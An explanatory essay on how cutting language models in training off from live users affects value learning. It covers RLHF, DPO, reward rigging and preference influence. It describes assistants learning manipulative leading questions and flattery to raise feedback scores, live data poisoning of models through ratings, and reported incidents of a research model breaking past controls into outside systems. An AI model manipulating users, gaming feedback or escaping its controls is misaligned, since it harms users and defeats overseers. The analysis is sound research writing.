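# When restricting a model's access to real people degrades its value learning

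## How models learn what people want, and what access to people means

Value learning is the part of training in which an AI model learns what people want and how to act on it. Most current work on it concerns language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains such a model to predict a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not train it to help people. The developer then adjusts the model using evidence about which replies people prefer. This second stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

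Evidence of what people want can come from judgements people gave in advance, from a second model that plays a user, or from live users who react to the model during training. Developers have reason to keep live users out, because an unfinished model can give bad advice and a model that learns from people's reactions can influence those reactions. But without live users, the model may be fitted to old data or to artificial users. How serious this problem is depends a good deal on what "access to people" means, since the phrase covers several arrangements that don't always occur together.

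### One letter, three kinds of training

Suppose a woman asks an assistant, "Help me write to my boss about cutting my hours." She has been ill and wants a four-day week until the summer, but she would rather not name the illness. She also has to keep working for him. Her message includes very little of this, and a model that has learned what people want should either guess the rest or ask.

A developer who works from collected preference data never meets the person making a request. The developer pays annotators to read requests, compare two or more draft replies to each, and mark which is better. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in much this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked replies to about 33,000 requests. A second model, the reward model,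 learned to predict their rankings. In the final stage of training, InstructGPT wrote replies to 31,000 requests that had no human labels, and the reward model scored those replies.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the user's part in a conversation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the simulator receives a private statement of intent, such as "get a four-day week without disclosing a diagnosis", and writes the user's messages one by one. The assistant sees only the messages. After at most five exchanges, two judge models that can see the intent each score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and training pushes the assistant towards a higher average score. The simulator is either an ordinary assistant model instructed to act as a user or a model fine-tuned on messages from real users.

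The third possibility is that the woman herself talks to the model in training. The company Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor serves the current version to its customers, turns their reactions into rewards, uses those to update the model's weights, then tests the new version and releases it. The reactions it tracks include whether an edit by the model stays in the customer's code and whether the customer sends a dissatisfied follow-up. For the letter, the equivalent signals would be whether she kept the draft or came back annoyed.

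### From comparisons to a trained model

An annotator's choice between two letters is one bit of information, and training needs a number. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adopt as their account of how people choose:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two drafts, and *r* is the reward, a score for how good each draft is. The formula converts the two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first draft. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the first draft leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. To train a reward model, the developer adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

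The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every reply to the same request changes nothing. The score ranks one letter against another but does not measure whether either is good. The formula also gives each draft a single score for all annotators. If half of them prefer a deferential letter and half prefer a firm one, the reward model gives the two letters equal scores, even though no annotator was indifferent.

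With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol π stands for the model in training (its "policy", the probabilities it gives to possible replies), *D* for the stock of requests, and π_ref for a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution over replies has moved from the frozen copy's. The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. It also stops the assistant from settling on one high-scoring letter for every occasion. A larger β holds the assistant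 closer to the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) instead weights the penalty by 1/β, so a larger β there means more pressure towards reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the objective above. Its best solution takes the starting model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to one. With β at 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of a draft by about 2.7; with β at 0.1, by about 22,000. The relation also works backwards. Anyone who knows how much more probable a reply has become, compared with the starting model, can recover its reward, up to a term that depends only on the request. Bradley-Terry compares two replies to the same request, so that term cancels,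 and what is left is a loss that involves only the assistant and the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, *D* is the set of comparisons, *y_w* is the letter the annotator chose, *y_l* is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen letter more likely and the rejected one less likely, each relative to the starting model. Pairs that the assistant currently ranks wrongly count for more. In the basic method, training only shifts the assistant's probabilities over letters that some model wrote earlier, and the assistant writes no new ones. *Coverage Improvement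 and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains that the comparisons usually stay fixed throughout training because human feedback is expensive and slow to gather.

### Four components of access

The mathematics doesn't specify whether the comparisons record the choices of strangers or of the woman with the letter; they may record either. "Access to people" therefore involves four questions: who wrote the request, which model wrote the reply, who judges the reply, and how soon that judgment is used to update the model.

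InstructGPT was trained on real requests, most of which customers typed into a test page where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they wrote. But earlier versions of the model wrote most of the replies that contractors compared, and the contractors didn't need the replies for their own lives. In early work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers both write the requests and choose between the replies, so each judge at least knew what they had asked for. As *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports, the team also retrained the model roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons from crowdworkers using the updated versions. The crowdworkers were therefore judging a recent model, and their choices soon influenced the next one. But they were still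 doing a paid task, and if they asked for a letter to an employer, they didn't send it.

A model can learn different things from the same replies depending on who judges them. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Logged conversations let a model learn from real users without interacting with them live. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They classified about 27% of the users' messages as renewed attempts that carry feedback, such as a request for more detail. A model rewrote each unsatisfactory reply using that feedback, and the rewrite was paired with the original for DPO. For requests with no useful follow-up, a reward model ranked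 64 candidate replies using a profile of the user, which a model had summarised from that person's past conversations. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the team kept only the users' messages and had a model from Meta's open Llama family regenerate the assistant's replies, so the users' feedback refers to replies that are no longer in the training data.

Meta has also used reactions from its own product, the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can attach a heart emoji to a reply (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, and the hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, which would include the letter. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety to train a new model. Real users judge the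 new model indirectly, because the reward model that scores it learned from their reactions to earlier models.

In simulated training, no people take part in any component while the model trains, though the judge can vary. Suh and colleagues use judge models that know the hidden intent. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user can also rate each reply in the first person, so the same model plays the user and judges the assistant. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulator on human conversations, freezes it, and rewards the assistant for completing the task.

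| Method | Who wrote the request | Which model wrote the reply | Who judges it | How soon the verdict changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed set of comparisons | Users or annotators, depending on the set | An earlier model | Usually annotators | Once, after collection ends |
| RLHF with a reward model (InstructGPT) | Mostly customers | Mostly earlier models in the comparisons; the current model in the final stage | Contractors, then a reward model that predicts them | Contractors: after a round of collection. Reward model: at the next training step |
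| Weekly RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | Crowdworkers | Recent models, replaced about weekly | The same crowdworkers, through a reward model | About a week |
| Logged conversations (Jin's method) | Real users | A different model from the one they talked to | The users' follow-ups, or a reward model with a user profile | After the log closes |
| Reward model of user signals (Meta AI) | Real users | Earlier models for the reactions; the current model in training | Real users, through a predictor of their reactions | In batches |
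| Simulated user | A language model, sometimes after a real opening message | The current model | Judge models, the simulator or a measure of task success | At the next training step |
| Live loop (Composer) | Real users | The current model, or very nearly | The same users | About five hours |

### Two meanings of "online"

In most of the technical literature, "online" training does not involve live users. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training under controlled conditions. Both versions take their requests from the same fixed dataset. The offline version also takes its replies from that dataset, while in the online version the current model writes new replies and a preference model picks the winner. The preference model is trained on the same comparisons that the offline version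 uses. The online version did better in the paper's tests, but contact with people cannot explain the gap, because no person is involved after those comparisons are made.

A training method can be called "online" even when no human judges anything. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains shopping assistants with an online method, but a large Llama model replaces the human judge throughout.

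Other authors mean something stronger. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines online RLHF as the case where the developer can gather more preference data during training. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes this as a loop. In each round, the current model writes several replies to a request, the developer receives a new preference label, and the refitted reward model shapes the assistant from the next round on. People therefore judge the model's replies as it changes, but the judge can still be an annotator with no stake in the letter, as in Anthropic's weekly rounds. Bai and colleagues called those rounds "online" but noted that this usage was unconventional, because they trained a new model each time and the term normally implies continuing to train the same one.

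A live loop requires more than either sense of "online". The current model has to be updated using real users' reactions to it, and the updated model has to go back to real users. Readers therefore need to check who supplied the judgments before treating results about "online" methods as evidence about live contact.

### Three yardsticks

Suppose an assistant drafts a letter for a woman asking her employer for a four-day week, and she answers "perfect". Her answer expresses approval in the moment, which is also what a thumbs-up or a heart records. The task succeeds if the employer grants the request. A month later, when she knows the consequences, she may think the letter served her well, or she may wish she had never sent it, perhaps because it won her the hours but soured the working relationship. A developer has to choose whether to train on her immediate approval, the task's success or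 her later judgement, often without being able to observe all three.

Liang and colleagues measured all three in one experiment. They recruited 200 participants, who shopped with a chatbot's help for an item that met a stated requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants couldn't see the items' features, so they had to rely on what the chatbot told them. They rated the chatbot right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement and could return it, and participants gave a second rating. A participant's success score was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid.

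One chatbot was trained on immediate feedback. People rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 once they knew the outcome. Its average success was −0.16, worse than if everyone had bought nothing, and its regret rate was 64%. The other chatbot was trained on feedback that a judge gave after seeing a simulated outcome. Its first rating was similar, at 3.69, so immediate ratings alone would not have distinguished the two. But once people knew the outcome, they rated it 3.71, and it had an average success of 0.43 and a regret rate of 23%.

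Liang and colleagues explain the difference using two quantities. Foresight value is the benefit a person expects, given their beliefs when the conversation ends. The chatbot helped form those beliefs, so it can raise its rating by making the person too hopeful. Hindsight value is the expected benefit according to a model of the world that the conversation does not alter, so the chatbot cannot raise it by creating false hope. Both chatbots in the study learned from a simulated judge, so the result concerns when the verdict is given, not whether a live person gives it. Shopping is also a favorable test case, because the requirement was explicit and the outcome arrived within minutes.

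Evidence closer to the letter comes from Anthropic's own product. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had models screen 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. In a group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives and former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and then regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical remark. The team found signs of actions that people came to see as not their own in only 0.018% of conversations, but this is probably an undercount, since regret shows up only if the person returns to the same conversation to express it. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges that carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions.

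Choosing a measure of success is harder when a model is retrained quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit, which is soon enough for a five-hour training cycle. But an employer may take two weeks to answer a letter, and a developer retraining as often as Cursor could produce more than sixty versions of the model before anyone knew whether the first letter had worked. For coding, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent and clearer as models take on longer tasks, because users will then be judging a finished result.

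## The case for keeping models in training away from live users

Most of the case for restriction follows from the fact that a model learning from people's reactions also influences those reactions. Proponents don't deny that users know things about their own wants that an annotator can't, but they worry that a model scored on what people say they want could raise its score by changing what people say. They also cite harm, privacy and sabotage, which would be reasons for restriction even if no model ever influenced anyone.

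### How a leading question raises the score

Suppose an assistant writes letters for people who want shorter hours. Eighty per cent of them want a personal letter that leaves the reason vague, and twenty per cent want a formal request that cites company policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant's personal letters are worth 0.6 to people who want one, its formal letters are worth 0.9 to people who want one, and the wrong kind of letter is worth 0. The assistant asks each person which kind to write, writes it, and gets a score for how well it did what the person asked.

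If the question is neutral, everyone asks for what they want:

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.66$$

The measured value and the real value are both 0.66. Now suppose the assistant asks, "Managers take a formal request more seriously, so shall I write one?" Ninety per cent of people say yes, including everyone who wanted a formal letter all along. The measured value treats all of them as people who want A:

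$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.87$$

But seventy per cent of people now have a letter they didn't want, so the real value is much lower:

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.24$$

Each person whom the question moves from B to A adds 0.3 to the measured total and takes 0.6 off the real one.

The assistant can learn to mislead people without planning to, because training tries variations and reinforces whatever scores well, and the leading question scores better. A larger sample of users wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 0.87 more precisely. The direction of the pressure depends on what the assistant is good at. If it were better at personal letters, it would score higher by steering people away from formal requests.

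The example assumes that the disappointment of the seventy per cent never affects the score. If enough of them came back to complain before the next update, the leading question could lose its advantage. The example also assumes that they were wrong to change their minds. If managers do take formal requests more seriously, and these people are served as well as anyone else who gets a formal letter, then the real value is also 0.87 and the question was good advice. The measured score is the same either way, so a developer who sees only the score can't tell advice from manipulation.

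### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalise this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They study an agent that learns its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, while acting to maximise that same reward. Learning and acting at the same time, which is what they mean by "online", makes a person's feedback something the agent can optimise.

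A learning process, written ρ, takes the full history *h* of the agent's actions and observations and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function *R*. Weighting the candidates by those probabilities gives an average reward function for that history:

$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

The process is *unriggable* if the agent can't shift this average, in expectation, by choosing how to behave. In symbols, the sum

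$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

has to come out the same for every policy π, where ξ stands for the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. The same must hold from any point partway through. If it doesn't, the process is *riggable*. The letters fail this test. A neutral question leads on average to 0.2*R*_A + 0.8*R*_B, and the leading question leads to 0.9*R*_A + 0.1*R*_B, so the assistant picks its own reward function by picking its wording.

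An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. The right reward function is a fact about the environment, and the agent's actions can only reveal it:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Here μ is a possible environment and η is a fixed rule that assigns the correct reward function to each environment. The agent's behaviour affects what evidence it sees, and so its beliefs about μ, but not what is true in μ. In the letters example, such a process would base the reward on what each person wanted before the assistant spoke. The leading question would then score 0.24 and the neutral one 0.66, so the agent would have an incentive to ask the neutral question instead.

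Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent which career to follow and adopts whatever answer that parent gives. Becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals the answer, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, which is rigging. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The odds are then even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the outcome depends on which one the child asks.

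Even odds do not fully protect against manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides which colour it plays. Normally it earns a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a one-half chance, so the process is unriggable. A reward-maximising agent will make the swap anyway, because it is far easier to lose on purpose than to win.

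A more serious fault of riggable processes is that they can lead a learner to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking her is the worse choice by the standards of both careers. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions produces a guaranteed loss like this.

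They also trained simple agents on a twelve-square grid with money at one edge, a stethoscope at the other, and a parent on either side. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent took its reward function from the first parent it asked. A comparison agent treated the mother's answer as correct, whether or not it asked her. The table gives the value of the best policy each agent could learn, with "Real" meaning the value judged by what the mother would say.

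| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, real | Comparison agent, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to give either answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent learned not to ask, because while it stayed uncertain it could collect half the banker's reward by walking straight to the money. An assistant could fail the same way, since it may score well by not asking what someone wants. The experiment is tiny and was designed to produce these pathologies, so it shows that the logic works but not how often real systems behave this way.

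Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't interfere with it, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise what the envelope *would have* contained if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by interfering. For the letters, the counterfactual is what the woman would have asked for if she had never met the assistant. Nobody can observe that directly, but preference data from people who haven't yet talked to the model is a workable approximation. This is probably the best theoretical argument for collecting data in advance.

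This approach has a drawback, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. A learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". The model can influence users through the same channel that would let them correct its mistaken idea of what they want. A developer who closes that channel has to get a great deal right beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some "almost unriggable" compromise exists.

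### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

A live loop such as Composer's differs from these agents in that each update rewards a reply only for the reaction that followed it, not for what users will want next month. The leading question is still rewarded, because the question and the answer fall within one conversation. Slower influence, such as making people fonder of the kind of letter the model writes well, might not increase the reward measured in training.

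Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examine when that protection holds. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. A news recommender built to predict clicks can do better by predicting more accurately or by making its audience more predictable. It might drive moderate readers away or change what the remaining readers like. Krueger and colleagues don't regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A working collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing crashes.

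"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive as present if the behaviour would raise the score, and as hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. The paper tests what hides an incentive with a prediction task. Its two targets both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each in any single round. But predicting more than 0.5 for one target makes the other less variable in the next round, and therefore easier to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way didn't use this trick. They often did when population-based training was added, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth, although the scoring rule was the same.

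In a simulated news service, the same outer layer produced recommenders that changed users' interests earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the simulation so that recommendations would shift users' interests to some degree, and they tested whether the training method made the shift larger. As a remedy, they tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

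Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a common way to hide such incentives, but a "potentially brittle" one if developers don't know what it is hiding. The same problem can arise in live training. A company that updates a model every few hours and then keeps whichever version retains the most customers over a quarter has added an outer layer of selection, which could favour slow influence on users even though no single update does.

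### When people's preferences change

Neither paper says much about which preferences should count once a person has changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build their framework around that question. They let the reward depend on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can alter. A developer then has to choose whose evaluation to add up. Two of the options are:

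$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In these formulas, *s* is the situation and *a* is the AI's action. The real-time objective scores each moment by what the person thinks at that moment, which is roughly what a recommender does when it learns from clicks. The initial objective scores every moment by what the person thought at the start.

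Carroll and colleagues' central example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a believer, and he rates each later theory +100. The total is positive by the third step, so for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under the real-time objective is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general version for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change.

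A short horizon is also an incomplete safeguard. It rules out influence that takes many steps to work, but it can hide the long-term harm of tricks that work quickly. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead will account for that loss. A training loop that scores each reply by the user's reaction within the hour has this weakness.

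The analysis so far supports restriction, but Carroll and colleagues also criticize the initial objective, which on one reading corresponds to a reward model that the developer fixes before training. They imagine a developer who learns a reward model from Charlie's current preferences, then trains a therapy chatbot on simulated conversations. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The objective may even push a person away from their starting point. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system makes him one, but he is miserable in that life.

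Ordinary RLHF has a version of this problem too. Annotators judge a reply after reading it, so a model can get better ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and conclude that each one either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy. Their paper is therefore weaker support for isolation than its examples suggest. Keeping live reactions out of training removes the direct reward for changing people's minds, but it may tie the model to whatever they thought when the data was collected.

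### The risk in modelling people at all

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make a broader argument in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. It applies to any system that contains a model of what people approve of, whether that model came from live users, stored comparisons or another source. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work, and their main concern is that modelling people makes such a system's work harder to check.

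Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and experts like the design. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, the experts' approval is good evidence, because the system had no way to aim for it. If the system can also predict what experts approve of, the design might be good or might only look good. The experts would struggle to tell which, because the system has modelled the judgement they are using. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's marks rise, they become a worse measure of what the student knows.

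They add that mistakes in such a system could be more dangerous. If a programmer gets a sign wrong and the system minimises its objective instead of maximising it, the error is less dangerous when the objective is about puzzles than when it is about human welfare. A good model of people also gives a system most of what it needs to manipulate them, and a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. As alternatives, they want more practical work on systems with formal task specifications, limits on side effects, and secure containment.

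This argument is hard to apply to language models. Kumar and Garrabrant note that a system trained on human text is much more likely to develop a model of people than one trained in an artificial world, and every language model starts from human text. Keeping users out of later training at most limits how much the model learns about which of its own replies win approval, and doesn't remove what it already knows about people. The argument also counts against simulated users, a common substitute for live ones, because a simulated user is itself a model of a person. Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledge that it's unclear how to get useful work from a system that doesn't model people, since people's wishes are hard to specify any other way.

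### Harm, privacy and poisoning

The practical case doesn't depend on a theory of influence, because an unfinished model may simply be bad for the people who use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), one reason OpenAI gives for its strict controls on research is that research models have not yet been through the safety training and review that release requires. In July 2026, one of the company's research models, which was never meant for release, got past the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No users were involved, but the incident shows that a developer can be badly wrong about what an unfinished model will do.

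This reason for keeping a model away from users is strong early in training. It is weaker for a training loop like Cursor's, which starts from a working product and tests each version before release. But a working product can also get worse between versions, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made it flatter users.

Training on live conversations also puts users' privacy at risk. A user may tell the assistant about her illness, and that message could enter a training run the same day. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them for other people, and removing one person's words from a trained model is much harder than deleting them from a database. Simulated users have no private information of their own to expose, and paid annotators know that the developer will read what they write. But logged conversations and fine-tuned simulators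 also draw on real people's messages, so they raise the same concern. Privacy is therefore a reason for caution about any use of customers' messages, and live training adds to the risk mainly by leaving less time to remove names and other identifying details.

Some users will also try to corrupt the model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes poisoning before deployment from "live data poisoning", which exploits a system's ability to keep learning. In its example, a travel assistant learns from ratings which flight providers people like, and an attacker's ratings shift it towards the results the attacker prefers. The paper recommends watching for signs such as a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region.

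A small number of malicious ratings may be enough to teach a model misinformation. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested this by mixing varying numbers of poisoned examples into varying amounts of ordinary user feedback. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the total, and its effect was statistically significant with 100. The paper tentatively suggests that poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback pushes it in directions mostly unrelated to the attack, so adding more ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the attack's effect.

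If this pattern holds at scale, a large user base offers less protection than it seems to. A hundred examples would be 0.01% of the million that Meta used to train its predictor of heart reactions, although Meta's separate scores for helpfulness and safety might weaken such an attack. The same ratings would also do damage without a live loop, in a dataset that a developer saved and used months later, but the developer would have had that time to find them. Contractors could sabotage their ratings too, but a company knows who they are and can compare their work.

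### What would replace live users

Almost none of this is a reason to hide real requests from a model. The influence argument applies when the person who has just talked to the model also provides the feedback used to train it. Developers can still use real requests if they have someone else judge the replies, as OpenAI did when it had contractors judge InstructGPT's replies to its customers' prompts. Contractors can be fooled, but the developer can pay them to check facts and can compare their judgments. Simulated users and tasks with checkable results remove people from the process altogether.

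Another substitute is feedback from an AI system that applies written principles. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, a model answers provocative requests, criticises its answers against a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites them. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward as in ordinary RLHF. People wrote the principles, and in the 2022 version they still supplied the comparisons used to train helpfulness, while the AI judge supplied those for harmlessness.

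Anthropic has since extended the method. Its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for its guidance. Anthropic said Claude models use this constitution to generate training conversations and rank possible replies.

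Nothing a model says to a user can change principles written before training. But the judge that applies them reads the model's replies, and a reply can exploit the judge's weaknesses just as it can flatter an annotator. Written principles also leave out most of what value learning is meant to capture. A principle against bullying a woman into sending a formal letter, for example, doesn't specify which letter she wants.

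Restricting a training run's internet access is a different measure from keeping the model away from live users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of models test the barriers. The purpose is to stop a model from reaching outside systems. On 20 September 2026, for instance, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured name server, as 日本時事新聞 describes. A run without internet access can still use human feedback, because developers can load a file of human comparisons or a reward model built from them, and could add customers' reactions in periodic batches. OpenAI states in its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it aligns its models to human preferences in post-training, before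 deployment.

### Contact at release

The main reply to the case for restriction is that every commercial assistant eventually reaches the public anyway, and developers plan to learn from what happens then. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "learning from iterative deployment" among the company's principles. On this view, isolation delays the model's first contact with people until far more of them are exposed at once, and leaves the developer with less practice at noticing trouble.

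Even if isolation makes each training run uninfluenceable, the process can still be riggable from one version to the next, because a deployed model can influence the data used to train its successor. Suppose the assistant spends a year nudging people towards requesting formal letters. The developer then collects fresh preference data with a neutral question, and ninety per cent of people ask for a formal letter. The old model influenced these answers, although the new dataset looks uninfluenced. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about lock-in, arguing that periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because people whose preferences the system has already changed will sincerely report the new ones.

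Defenders of restriction can accept this and still argue that postponement is worthwhile. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that choosing between finished systems also favours those that fool their auditors, but they argue that this pressure is weaker because it acts less often. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. A company that trains in isolation and releases a few versions a year gives influence only a few chances to build up, and between releases its testers can study a model that isn't changing. The advantage depends on how the developer uses that time and on whether it can get new preference data from people whose wishes earlier versions haven't shaped, which gets harder as more people use assistants.

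## The case for learning from live people

People often don't know what they want until they see a draft. The woman writing to her boss may not have decided whether to mention her health, and if the first draft mentions it, she may find she minds. Preference data collected last year can show what people in her position usually chose, but it can't contain her answer to "Do you want to give a reason?" because nobody had asked her.

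Something similar happens often in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. One user asked for a 2,000-word essay, read the result, and replied "i said 2000 + word". The original request hadn't said that 2,000 words was a minimum, and this became clear only after the user saw the essay. Jin and colleagues, who report the exchange, found that in 83% of messages after the fifth turn of a conversation, users were retrying a task and giving some feedback. Conversations this long probably overrepresent tasks that went badly, but a model also has the most to learn from those tasks.

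*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* notes that developers often fix rewards and collect demonstrations before training begins, when people know least about what information would help the learner. By contrast, people who explain a goal to one another keep communicating throughout and respond to what the other person does. Jin and colleagues add that a fixed set of verdicts can't reflect later changes in goals and circumstances.

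This argument supports two conclusions. One is that a model should ask and listen while it helps someone, which it could do even if its developer had stopped training it. The other is that developers should train models on real exchanges, because a model has to learn when to ask and how to interpret the answer. Most of the theory is about asking and listening during use, so the conclusion about training needs separate evidence.

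### Assistance games

In the mid-2010s, some researchers discussed a plan that relied entirely on a fixed record of human behaviour. As *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes it, a developer would take a large database of that behaviour, such as the internet, infer from it a reward function representing human values, and train an AI to maximise that function. Inferring what people want from what they do is called inverse reinforcement learning.

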